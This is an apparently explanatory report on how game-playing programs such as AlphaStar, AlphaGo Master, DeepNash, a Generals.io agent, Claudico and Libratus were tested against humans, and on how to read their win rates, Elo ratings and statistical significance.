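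Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar's speed with that of human players by counting "effective" actions, a measure meant to leave out redundant ones. Depending on the race played, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute and people averaged 165 to 205. AlphaStar's highest peaks were 571 to 823, compared with 873 to 4,166 for people. A person cannot make 4,166 separate decisions in a minute, but Korzekwa explains that players can hold down a key to repeat an order very quickly, for example to turn a whole group of larvae into soldiers. Human peaks are therefore still a doubtful standard for how fast a program should be allowed to fight.

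AlphaStar's interface still gave it some advantages. It received lists of units instead of a picture, including details that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit could fire again. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map. It could aim more accurately than people at places outside its camera view, though less accurately at places inside it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view at all, but the paper applies that rule only to certain actions, such as placing buildings.

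This table applies Canaan and colleagues' dimensions to the two tests.

| Dimension | December 2018 | Online games, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | List of visible units across the whole map | List of units, with some details hidden outside the camera view |
| Output | Up to 50 actions in five seconds | Up to 22 actions in five seconds |
| Experience | Up to 200 years of play per agent | 44 days of training, with thousands of games running at once |
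| Knowledge | Learned from human games; opponents had no published AlphaStar games to study | Learned from 971,000 human games; opponents did not know who they were playing |
| Compute | 16 of Google's AI chips per agent in training; one graphics card in play | 32 chips per agent in training; one graphics card in play |
| Psychological | No nerves or fatigue | No nerves or fatigue |
| Common sense | Only what it learned from StarCraft | Only what it learned from StarCraft |

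The revisions dealt mainly with input and output, which people also regulate when they play each other. TLO, who advised on the limits, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. He co-authored the paper, so his approval is informed but not independent. He also told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", with one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack often ending the game. That description is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's claim in January that speed was not the reason AlphaStar had won.

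Vinyals and colleagues also tested how speed affected the program's strength. They trained Protoss agents under different action limits and rated them against other programs on a single map. Halving the limit lowered the agents' rating by only 4 Elo points, while cutting it to a tenth lowered it by 395. Removing the limit lowered the rating by 148 points, possibly because the agents then spent their training perfecting small battles instead of learning a variety of strategies. So the method did not depend on a loose speed limit, as Pietikäinen had suspected it did. The camera mattered more than the January leaderboard suggested, at least for agents trained only to imitate people, which beat one of the game's built-in opponents 87% of the time with the camera and 96% without it.

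These experiments do not show how much speed contributed to the wins over TLO and MaNa, because the agents in them played against programs. A direct test would have the same agent play the same professionals under several speed limits. The 2019 online games were not such a test, because they changed the training, maps, races and opponents along with the limits.

### The games on Battle.net

DeepMind tested the revised AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which matches players of similar strength and updates their ratings after each game. Most European players chose to take part. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know which games were against a program. It played all three races, with a separate agent for each, on four of the seven maps then in use.

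Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its opponents behaved normally. They could not try tricks that work only against computers, and AlphaStar could not benefit from opponents being nervous about facing it. But anonymity also prevented anyone from studying the program over a series of games. Vinyals and colleagues say that their test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it.

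DeepMind tested agents from three stages of training. It stopped testing the middle-stage agents early, while their ratings were still rising, because people had identified the anonymous accounts. One clue, according to Korzekwa, was that the suspected accounts never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units. DeepMind spread the final agents' games over several accounts.

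Each final agent played 30 games, starting from a rating based on the middle stage's results. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it | Ranked players above it | Expected win rate against TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | about 60 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | about 130 | 31% |
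| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | about 220 | 19% |

The paper's headline figure, "above 99.8%", summarises these three results. The comparison group was the roughly 90,000 people, most of them not professionals, who had played enough in recent months to have a league placing on the European server. An earlier AlphaStar agent, trained only to imitate human games, rated above 84% of them. Nearly all the players strong enough to test whether the final agents were better than the best humans were in the remaining 0.2% or on another region's server.

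TLO's rating was about 6,334, higher than all three agents'. DeepMind calculated it from his last 200 games to check its method, and the result was almost the same as Battle.net's figure. The expected win rates in the table come from Blizzard's formula for relating ratings to results. They are rough, because each agent's rating is based on 30 games and has a standard error of at least 130 points. The Protoss agent might have been slightly stronger or slightly weaker than TLO, but the Zerg agent was very probably weaker.

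In January, DeepMind had estimated that its best agents rated above 7,000. The final agents all rated more than 700 points below that. The tighter limits could explain part of the difference, as could the extra maps and races, or an internal leaderboard that overestimated how well the agents would do against people.

### Why Grandmaster level is not superhuman

Grandmaster, the top league on Battle.net, has room for 200 players in each region. Players who reach it play about as well as strong professionals and the best amateurs. A superhuman program would have to be better than the strongest player in that league, but dozens of European players had higher ratings than even the Protoss agent.

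DeepMind's paper reports no arranged match between the final AlphaStar agents and a leading professional. The agents lost 29 of their 90 games. The clearest loss to a named top player was to MaNa in January, though he faced an unfinished version. Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the league below Grandmaster, beat an account during the online tests. He later concluded that it was AlphaStar, after watching it send workers to fight and lift its buildings off the ground when the game was already lost. When the paper came out, MaNa said he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses.

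Journalists and researchers sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. The headline of Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* suggests a win over the best, but the line beneath it reads that AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans". A timeline by Korzekwa (2020) dates superhuman play by StarCraft programs to 2018. AlphaStar's only matches against professionals that year were the ten games against TLO and MaNa. In those games, the program could see the whole map and fought faster than Korzekwa himself had found people could.

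## Testing against anonymous players and reading their ratings

A program on a public game server can play hundreds of opponents in a few weeks without anyone recruiting them. DeepMind tested AlphaStar, its Stratego program DeepNash and a new version of AlphaGo this way, and Meta anonymously entered its Diplomacy program Cicero in an online league. Such a test usually produces a win rate and a rating. To judge either, a reader needs to know who the opponents were, what they knew about the program, and how the server turns results into ratings.

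### What each side knows

When a program plays under an ordinary username, its opponents do not know they are facing a program, just as patients in a blind medical trial do not know whether they are getting the real drug. In both cases, expectations cannot affect the result. The opponents play normally, as the people who met AlphaStar online did, but they cannot prepare for the program.

Sokota and colleagues point out that DeepNash's opponents thought they were playing people, so they had no reason to look for mistakes that only programs make. They also did not know that DeepNash played a fixed strategy, so a player who found a weakness could not know it would still be there in the next game.

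Developers also rarely know how hard a stranger is trying, or how many people are behind the accounts. On Generals.io, Straka and colleagues confirmed that one top player used three accounts and another used six. During their test, the program's closest rival in the site's weekly rankings was Perihelion in three weeks and Sinyth in a fourth, but both accounts belong to the same person, better known as Mithraaaa. Some accounts belong to other programs, including 3 of the 24 opponents that their program played most often.

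The server's matchmaking also affects the result. Gravon, the site where DeepNash played, requires ranked players to regularly play opponents of similar strength, which stops anyone from climbing the ranking by beating beginners. But a small site has few strong players online at any time, so a program may play the same people repeatedly. Two people accounted for a third of the Generals.io program's games.

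### Excluded games, consent and disclosure

Online games often end because somebody loses their connection or walks away, so developers need a rule for which games count, ideally written before the first game. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games. They excluded three games from its rating, two because an earlier version of the program had played them and one because a human error made it time out. The exclusions matter little, since even three more losses on top of the 50 games would have lowered DeepNash's win rate only from 84% to 79%.

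Straka and colleagues left out 31 games between their own two accounts and 67 unrated games. In a separate series against an older program, they counted a loss that their own connection failure had caused. Counting such losses is stricter than excluding them, and it keeps researchers from blaming the connection for a lost position.

Developers have handled consent in different ways. Gravon's owner agreed to the DeepNash test, but the players did not know they were part of an official evaluation. AlphaStar's opponents had opted in to possibly playing against it. The Generals.io program connected through the site's public interface for bots, and its two strongest human opponents knew what they were playing, according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. They could therefore look for weaknesses that only a program would have.

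### AlphaGo's sixty wins as Master

On 29 December 2016, an unknown account began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. It took the name Master, moved to the FoxGo server, and by 4 January had won 60 games without a loss. DeepMind then revealed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, describing the matches as "unofficial online games at fast time controls", meant to check that the new version was working.

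Master was an anonymous program, but most of the usual doubts about the skill and effort of unknown players do not apply to its opponents. 9to5Google reported that Master accepted games only from professionals. The program played 44 of them, including Ke Jie three times and the South Korean star Park Junghwan five times. Opponents also had a reason to try, because the Chinese professional Gu Li, after losing to Master, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat it.

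The blinding was weak. Master played about ten games a day with little rest, and by its fiftieth win there was an "essentially universal consensus" that it was a program, according to American Go E-Journal's *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (2017). People still argued about whether it was AlphaGo, though DeepMind had privately told Ke Jie beforehand that it was.

All the games were fast. In the first thirty, players had no general thinking time, only three periods of 20 or 30 seconds. Players could reuse a period until they overran it, and they lost the game if they used up all three. Later games added one minute at the start. The only real exception was the veteran Nie Weiping, whom Master offered one-minute periods because of his age. Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, told Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* that a fast pace favours computers, but he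 expected results in slow games to correlate strongly with those in fast ones. The same version of the program beat Ke Jie 3–0 in full-length games in May 2017, which supports his expectation.

One further game ended in a tie when the Chinese professional Chen Yaoye lost his connection. CGTN's *Who's next?* counts 61 games, including the tie, while the usual record of 60–0 leaves it out. For 60–0, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the win rate is 94% to 100%. Counting the tie as a failure lowers the bottom end to 91%. At this speed, AlphaGo was therefore better than top professionals beyond reasonable doubt, and the evidence covers dozens of styles of play instead of one champion's. The games provide much less evidence about whether AlphaGo had weaknesses, because nobody had more than a week to look for them.

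### How Elo ratings work

Master needed no rating, because its opponents were famous and it beat them all. Most tests on public servers depend on ratings, and most game ratings descend from the system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. It predicts a player's expected score, meaning the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give 0.5. Turned round, the formula converts a score into a rating gap:

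d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

A score of 80% means four points won for each one lost. This score corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 241 points, the figure for Obscuro's match.

After each game, the system moves the player's rating towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose a program rated 2000 plays someone rated 1759, and K is 20. The program's expected score is 0.8, so it gains 4 points for a win and loses 16 for a defeat. If it wins four games out of five, the gains and losses cancel and its rating stays put. If it wins more often than that, its rating rises until the prediction matches its results.

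A high value of the constant K lets a rating keep up with an improving player, but it also lets a few lucky games push the rating too high. Straka and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a rating reflects about the last 400/K games, which is 40 games for K = 10 and 10 games for K = 40. For a player of constant strength who meets accurately rated opponents, the typical error in the rating is about √(87K) points, or roughly 30 points at K = 10 and 60 at K = 40.

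### How uncertain a rating is

A plain Elo rating comes without a margin of error, but one can estimate it from the number of games. If a player scores p over n games against opponents of known strength, the standard error of the rating is about

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

DeepNash won 84% of 50 games, so the estimated Elo difference between it and its opponents has a standard error of 67 points. For the Generals.io program, which won 82.5% of 1,147 games, the standard error is 14 points.

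OpenSkill, the rating system that Generals.io uses, represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the player's skill and shrinks as the player completes more games. The site shows players a cautious figure, μ − 3σ, which it calls stars. If the bell curve is right, there is about a 0.1% chance that a player's true skill is below that figure.

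Subtracting three standard deviations from a player's mean rating keeps a newcomer with three lucky wins off the top of the table, but it also favours people who play a lot. A player with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 2 gets 104 stars, while a player with a mean of 112 and a standard deviation of 4 gets only 100, even though the second player is probably better. Generals.io also deducts about one star a day from anyone inactive for more than 48 hours. Both rules favour a program, which can play all day, every day.

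### Separate pools and compressed gaps

A rating describes a player's results within one pool of players. Elo moves points from the loser to the winner, so it determines the rating gaps between players who have met, directly or through a chain of opponents, but the overall level is arbitrary. Ratings from two servers whose players never meet therefore cannot be compared. Even within one pool, a rating depends on K, which sets how far a single game can move it. Straka and colleagues calculated their program's Elo rating from the same games with three values of K and got 2002, 2128 and 2305.

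Rating gaps can also mislead in games where good players randomise. If A scores 80% against B, and B scores 80% against C, the Elo formula puts A 482 points above C and predicts that A will score 94% against C. Sokota and colleagues warn that in Stratego the real margin can be smaller than the formula predicts.

To see why, take a made-up case in which 30% of games come down to a guess about hidden pieces that either player is equally likely to get right. A's score cannot exceed 85%, however good A is. If the Elo formula holds in the other 70% of games, A will score just under 85% against C, which corresponds to a rating gap of 296 points instead of 482. A rating earned against much weaker players is then a poor guide to results against the best players, because a strong player and a very strong one would both score close to 85% against the weaker players.

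### DeepNash on Gravon

DeepNash played its ranked games over two weeks in April 2022. It won 42 of them, which gave it a rating of 1799 and third place in Gravon's 2022 ranking, behind players rated 1868 and 1831. With a rating of 1778, it was also third in the site's all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. Gravon uses the rating system of the International Stratego Federation, which works much like Elo.

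Perolat and colleagues concluded that DeepNash had reached "a human expert level". DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), made the stronger claim that the program had "mastered" the game and earned "an all-time top-three ranking among human experts". Three years later, Sokota and colleagues wrote that "human players have remained superior" in Stratego.

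DeepNash could play at expert level and still be weaker than the best humans. The disagreement is about how strong its opponents were. Perolat and colleagues described Gravon as by far the largest online platform for Stratego and said that DeepNash had faced "top human players" there. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had left Gravon by then, that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top. If they are right, third place put DeepNash near the top of a small group that did not include the strongest players.

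Later results support Sokota and colleagues, although they had a rival program to promote. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 of 28 demonstration games against visitors, or 68%, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Vincent de Boer, who had worked on the program, had expected it to do very well at such an event. The games were casual and the interval for the win rate is wide, from 48% to 84%, but the opponents included the people missing from Gravon.

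The rating does not support a stronger claim either. If Gravon's points are worth about as much as Elo points, a 69-point deficit means the top-ranked player would have been expected to score about 60% against DeepNash. The standard error is 67 points, so DeepNash might have been as good as that player or much worse. A match between DeepNash and Ataraxos could have shown how far apart the two programs are, but DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer runs.

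### The Generals.io program

The Generals.io program Average Joe is the most thoroughly documented case of a program playing on a public ladder. Its developers already knew that a high rank doesn't show that a program can reliably beat the best players. An earlier program by two of them, zero v3, had reached the top 25 on the same ladder while winning only about 10% of its games against the best humans.

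Straka and colleagues ran the new program on two accounts from 8 April to 8 June 2026, without changing it. The program chose its moves on a laptop without a graphics card. The game limits everyone to one move every half-second. The program could use every turn, but it could not move faster than a person is allowed to.

In each of the ten weekly rankings that overlapped the test, one of the program's two accounts came first, with a lead of 2.7 to 20.4 stars. One account led in six weeks and the other in four. Having two accounts gave the program two chances to be lucky each week, which could have mattered in the closest week but hardly in the others.

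The program won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. That figure combines games against strong and weak opponents, so the results by opponent are more useful. The table leaves out games against bots, and the last two rows include 15 games played after the two months ended.

| Human opponents | Wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 stars | 306–40 | 88% |
| 80 to 89 stars | 198–37 | 84% |
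| 90 to 99 stars | 263–67 | 80% |
| 100 stars or more | 110–48 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa, all known accounts | 189–67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu, all known accounts | 32–18 | 64% |

Only 158 of the games were against people with 100 stars or more, but the program was clearly ahead in those too. Straka and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that an opponent would need 132 stars to win half the games, with an interval from 120 to 151. No human got above 109 during the test. When they used only games against opponents with at least 90 stars, the interval widened to between 108 and 217, because this meant extrapolating the curve well beyond the strongest people included.

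### Recalculating the ratings

The official rankings depend on hidden uncertainty values, penalties for inactivity and a season reset in the middle of the test. So Straka and colleagues collected all 173,776 ranked two-player games played on the ladder during those two months, merged the accounts they knew to belong together, and gave all 14,616 players the same starting rating. They then recalculated everyone's rating with Elo and OpenSkill, using three settings for each, and the program came first every time.

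To find out how much the program's Elo lead depended on luck, the researchers drew 62 days at random from the 62 days of games, so that some days appeared several times and others not at all. They then recalculated all the ratings from the drawn days. They repeated this 20,000 times and estimated the chance of another player being rated at least as high as the program from the share of draws in which that happened.

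| Elo constant | Program's lead | Chance that another player is rated at least as high | The same, counting only the 571 rivals with 100 or more games |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| K = 20 | 137 points | 6% | 3% |
| K = 40 | 156 points | 25% | 11% |

The lead is about the same size at K = 10 and K = 40, but the chance that another player matches the program rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 4. At K = 40, ratings reflect only about the last ten games, and with more than 14,000 rivals, somebody is likely to finish on a winning streak. At K = 20, the strongest rival in 43% of the draws had played only 50 to 100 games.

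These percentages measure how easily a particular rating formula could have put someone else on top, not the chance that another player is actually better than the program. A low K makes more sense for a program that never changes, since its games from April are as informative as its games from June. People do improve, but usually not by much in two months. The international chess federation also uses K = 10 for established players rated 2,400 or above.

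Straka and colleagues report over 95% confidence that the program was the strongest player on the ladder in five of their six calculations. Those calculations exclude rivals with fewer than 100 games, a cut-off chosen after the fact. With every rival included, only one of the three Elo calculations reaches 95%.

The OpenSkill results are just as sensitive to assumptions. Among the 571 active rivals, the chance that someone was at least as good as the program was between 0.7% and 2.3%. When Straka and colleagues let the uncertainty in each player's rating grow during inactivity, as the site's own penalties suggest, that chance rose to between 28% and 35%, because the ratings of people who had stopped playing became much less certain. Straka and colleagues report all these settings, so readers can see that the program stays first but that confidence in its rank depends partly on the assumptions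 chosen.

### What the direct records add

Head-to-head records avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on K or on assumptions about inactive players. The ladder's community considers Mithraaaa the best Generals.io player of all time, and Mithraaaa and shimatetsu tied for the highest human rating during the test.

Against Mithraaaa, the program's record of 189–67 corresponds to a lead of 180 Elo points, and a player of equal strength would do this well in fewer than one in 10¹⁴ such matches. The games were not independent, but no plausible correlation between them would bring that probability near the 5% threshold. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness in an opponent known to be a program, far more than Niemeijer had against Ataraxos, but won only about a quarter of them.

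The record against shimatetsu is much weaker evidence. Its one-sided p-value is 0.032, so the two-sided value is just over 0.06. The result also depends on games played after the two-month test. The score during the test was 25–17, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.14. The program then won seven of eight games in September, and Straka and colleagues included them. Adding games is harmless if the stopping date is fixed beforehand, but developers who can stop whenever the score looks good will get a p-value below 0.05 by luck more than 5% of the time. The program was probably better than shimatetsu, though 50 games are too few to say by how much.

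Other people have since built programs on the published code, and Average Joe has dropped to second on the ladder because of these new opponents. Its records against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu have not changed.

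## Deciding how many hands a poker match needs

A poker match needs far more hands than a Go match needs games. Poker is scored in chips, and one hand can be worth hundreds of times as much as another, whereas a win at Go counts the same whatever the margin.

The best-known matches between programs and professionals used heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards and bets in up to four rounds while shared cards appear on the table. Before the deal, one player puts in a small blind of 50 chips and the other a big blind of 100. Both start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

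Researchers usually give results in mbb per hand, meaning thousandths of a big blind won per hand on average. A player who always folded would lose about 750 mbb per hand, because they would lose half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other.

### The swing on a single hand

A player with an edge of 100 mbb per hand earns an average of a tenth of a big blind per hand, so losing one full stack of 200 big blinds wipes out the average profit from 2,000 hands. As Moravčík and colleagues explain, the better player can lose a short match by getting weaker cards or by making rare bluffs at the wrong moments.

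The standard error of the average result is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of one hand's result (its typical distance from the average) and n is the number of hands. In the 2017 match between the program Libratus and four professionals, s was about 13.6 big blinds, a figure that follows from the published results, as shown below. That is 136 times an edge of 100 mbb. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is still 136 mbb, more than the edge itself.

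The table shows how many hands give an 80% chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The formula is n = (2.80 × s / edge)², where 2.80 is the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. The last column uses the pace of the Libratus match, in which four professionals together played 6,000 hands a day.

| True edge (mbb per hand) | Hands needed | Days of play |
|---|---|---|
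| 200 | 36,000 | 6 |
| 150 | 65,000 | 11 |
| 100 | 145,000 | 24 |
| 50 | 580,000 | 97 |
| 25 | 2.3 million | 390 |

### Mirrored deals

Organisers can reduce the luck of the cards by dealing every hand twice with the sides swapped. Poker researchers call this duplicate scoring. It works like this:

1. Two professionals, A and B, form a pair and sit in separate rooms.
2. In the first room, A gets a pair of aces and the program a pair of kings.
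3. In the second room, the program gets the aces and B the kings, and the same shared cards are set to follow.
4. The organisers add the two results together.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example in which two humans, A and B, play the program in separate rooms with the same cards, but with the hands swapped. A wins 5,000 chips from the program with aces, and the program wins 10,000 from B with the same aces. The first room's result alone suggests that the human outplayed the program. Over both rooms, the program is 5,000 chips ahead, and each side has held the better cards once.

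The human players need separate rooms because the program's cards in one room are a human's cards in the other. If one human could signal their cards to the other, the second would know the program's hand.

The benefit of mirroring depends on ρ, the correlation between the program's results in the two rooms. The standard error becomes s × √((1 + ρ)/n), where s is the standard deviation without mirroring. ρ is negative if the program usually loses in one room when it has good cards in the other. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the standard error as much as doubling the number of hands.

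The correlation is never close to −1, because the betting soon differs between the rooms. Suppose that A and the program bet all their chips in the first room, and the program loses 20,000 chips when the last shared card wins the hand for A. In the second room, the program holds A's cards but folds early, so it loses 300 chips and gains nothing from the same lucky card. Mirroring also doesn't remove the luck in random choices, such as happening to bluff when the opponent has a strong hand. AIVAT, a method that subtracts estimated luck from poker results, removes more of this luck.

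The University of Alberta's program Polaris played mirrored matches at limit hold'em, where bets have a fixed size. According to Ganzfried, it played four matches of 500 hands against professionals in 2007, winning one, tying one and losing two. In 2008, an improved version won three matches, lost two and tied one. That counted as a victory, but a program no better than its opponents would win at least three of five decided matches half the time. The match count also leaves out how many chips each side won.

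### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

The first no-limit match against professionals took place at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 20,000 mirrored hands against each of Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. That February, Polk had ranked himself first in the world, Kim second, Li third and Les probably in the top ten. Such rankings are largely subjective, but other players had also put Polk first.

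The professionals shared a prize pool of $100,000. Each got at least $10,000, and the other $60,000 went to the top three in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer.

Claudico lost by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 92 mbb per hand. According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), poker professionals consider a margin like this "huge". The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie". Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, called the tie "a tremendous achievement".

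Polk objected. "I wouldn't say that's a tie," he wrote. "I'd say the humans have the edge" (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*).

Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, calls the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans" that was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If those levels are two-sided, the standard error was between 47 and 56 mbb. Using the Libratus figure of 13.6 big blinds for s gives a standard error of 48 mbb. The two-sided p-value is then about 0.057, and the 95% confidence interval for the humans' margin runs from −3 to 186 mbb. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) accurately describes the result as "on the very edge of the statistical test". Sokota and colleagues used a one-sided test for Ataraxos. On the same assumptions, that kind of test would have made the professionals' win significant, with p = 0.03.

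Sandholm also argued that the humans' lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in play money bet during the match, but this percentage has no bearing on whether luck explains the lead. If the professionals had kept winning at the same rate for 800,000 hands, the percentage would have been just as small, but their lead would have been six standard errors above zero.

The players' individual totals can also mislead. Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482. Li and Kim played mirrored hands, so Li was dealt the cards that Claudico held against Kim, and some of his profit may have come from better cards. Comparing the pairs is fairer. Li and Kim won about 600,000 chips together, and Polk and Les about 133,000.

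Poker players settle arguments on much less evidence. Ganzfried mentions a challenge match in which Kim beat another specialist, Nick Frame, by 139 mbb per hand over 15,000 hands. If results varied as much per hand as they did against Libratus, the standard error was about 111 mbb per hand, so Kim's win was less statistically significant than the professionals' win over Claudico.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

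A p-value above 0.05 means that two equal sides could plausibly have produced the result by luck, not that the sides are equal. Claudico's interval includes zero, but it also includes a human advantage of 186 mbb, and the best single estimate is 92 mbb, the margin by which the professionals won.

The match was also too short to reliably detect an advantage that large. If the professionals' true edge had been exactly 92 mbb, 80,000 hands would have produced a significant result only about 48% of the time. For a true edge of 50 mbb, the chance would have been about 18%. The lack of a significant result was therefore weak evidence that the two sides were equally strong, as in the Barrage Stratego series.

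To show that two players are about equal, researchers must first decide how small a difference counts as negligible, then play until the whole 95% interval fits inside that range. If they choose 50 mbb either way, they would need about 284,000 hands even if the score finished exactly level. That is three and a half times as many as Claudico played.

*Poker Arena* (2026), which tested seven language models over 50 tournaments, also calls the middle of its table "statistically a tie". But it explains that four models have overlapping intervals, so the tournaments "cannot rank them with confidence". This leaves open how much the four models differ.

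The Claudico match does give fairly good evidence that Claudico was not better than the four professionals as a group, because the interval barely extends below zero. Two years later, Sandholm said, "Certainly the AI was not better."

### Libratus

Sandholm's group scrapped Claudico and started again, according to Communications of the ACM. Their next program, Libratus, played heads-up no-limit hold'em against four specialists in the game at the same casino from 11 to 30 January 2017. Kim and Les returned, joined by Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Brown and Sandholm's paper *Libratus* describes all four as top-10 players.

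Spice reports in *Upping the Ante* that the organisers raised the number of hands by 50%, to 120,000, because the 80,000 played in the first match had been too few. This reduces the standard error by only 18%. To fit in the extra hands, the professionals played on more days and played two hands at a time, which may have reduced their concentration somewhat. They again played mirrored deals, with one member of each pair on the casino floor and the other isolated in a separate room.

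The prize pool was $200,000. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 was split according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. This gave them a reason to play well even if they expected to lose to Libratus, though the player in last place could fall further behind without losing any money.

Libratus won 1,766,250 chips. The blinds were 50 and 100, as Sandholm and Brown confirm in *Science AMA Series*, so it won 17,662.5 big blinds, or 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report a p-value of 0.0002 for this result, assuming the hands are independent and all have the same odds.

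Those figures are enough to recover the standard error. A two-sided p-value of 0.0002 means a result about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so

standard error ≈ 147 / 3.72 ≈ 39.5 mbb

s ≈ 39.5 × √120,000 ≈ 13,700 mbb, or about 14 big blinds

A significant result needs a lead of 1.96 standard errors, which is 77 mbb. This matches the lead that Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Sandholm, said the program needed, according to *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros*. Working back from his figure gives a standard error of 39.3 mbb and an s of 13.6 big blinds. The confidence interval for Libratus's edge runs from 70 to 224 mbb, so the program was clearly ahead, but the size of its edge is uncertain by a factor of three.

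Brown and Sandholm add that Libratus "also beat each of the humans individually", which is true of the chip totals. The intervals below use the same s and 30,000 hands per player.

| Professional | Chips lost | Loss (mbb per hand) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 | 139 to 447 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 | 20 to 328 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 | −61 to 246 |
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 | −125 to 182 |
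| All four | 1,766,250 | 147 | 70 to 224 |

The intervals for individual players are probably too narrow, because mirroring cancels luck in a pair's combined result but not in one player's. Even so, two of the intervals include zero. Burch and colleagues point out that nearly three weeks of full-time play gave Libratus a statistically significant result only against the four players combined.

### Overnight repairs and shared notes

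Libratus changed during the match. Before the match, it computed a strategy for a limited set of bet sizes. When an opponent made a different bet early in a hand, Libratus rounded the bet to a nearby size and responded as if the opponent had bet that amount.

Rounding can lead to large losses. Ganzfried describes a hand in which Claudico folded a playable hand after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. Because of rounding, it was following a strategy for a situation in which it had put in only about 7,000. Opponents who notice such errors can choose their bets to cause them.

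Each night, Libratus's software looked for first-round bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any it had prepared for. It chose three, computed responses on a supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning. About halfway through the match, Chou said that any weakness the professionals found "disappears the next day" (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*).

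The repairs weaken any claim about how one fixed version of Libratus would do against people who had weeks to study it. The professionals could find a weakness but might have only until the next morning to use it. The repairs do not affect the claim that the whole system, including its supercomputer, beat these four people over 20 days. Brown and Sandholm argue that the repairs would work against any opponent, since Libratus computed general strategies for the new bet sizes and mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' habits. They concede that one of its two repair methods was riskier and "even exploitative".

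It is also unclear how much the repairs helped. After nine days and 49,240 hands, Libratus led by 459,154 chips, or 93 mbb per hand. It then won 185 mbb per hand over the rest of the match. The difference is 92 mbb per hand with a standard error of about 80, so the scores alone are not enough to conclude that Libratus improved relative to its opponents.

The professionals compared notes every day. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Brown saying that they were "studying and strategizing together throughout the event". Their cooperation, along with Kim and Les's earlier experience against Claudico, strengthens the claim that Libratus could beat experts who were looking for its weaknesses. But the cooperation also makes the four players' results less independent, because they could adopt each other's bad ideas as easily as good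 ones.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both sides adapted, and say they give the confidence figures to show how much luck the game involves. Adaptation alone barely weakens the p-value, because learning about an opponent does not make the next deal any luckier. It mainly changes the meaning of the 147 mbb figure, which is an average over several versions of Libratus and four changing opponents. Daily variation in Libratus's true edge could matter more. If that edge typically varied by 100 mbb from one day to the next, the standard error would rise to about 45 mbb and p to about 0.001, which is still strong evidence.

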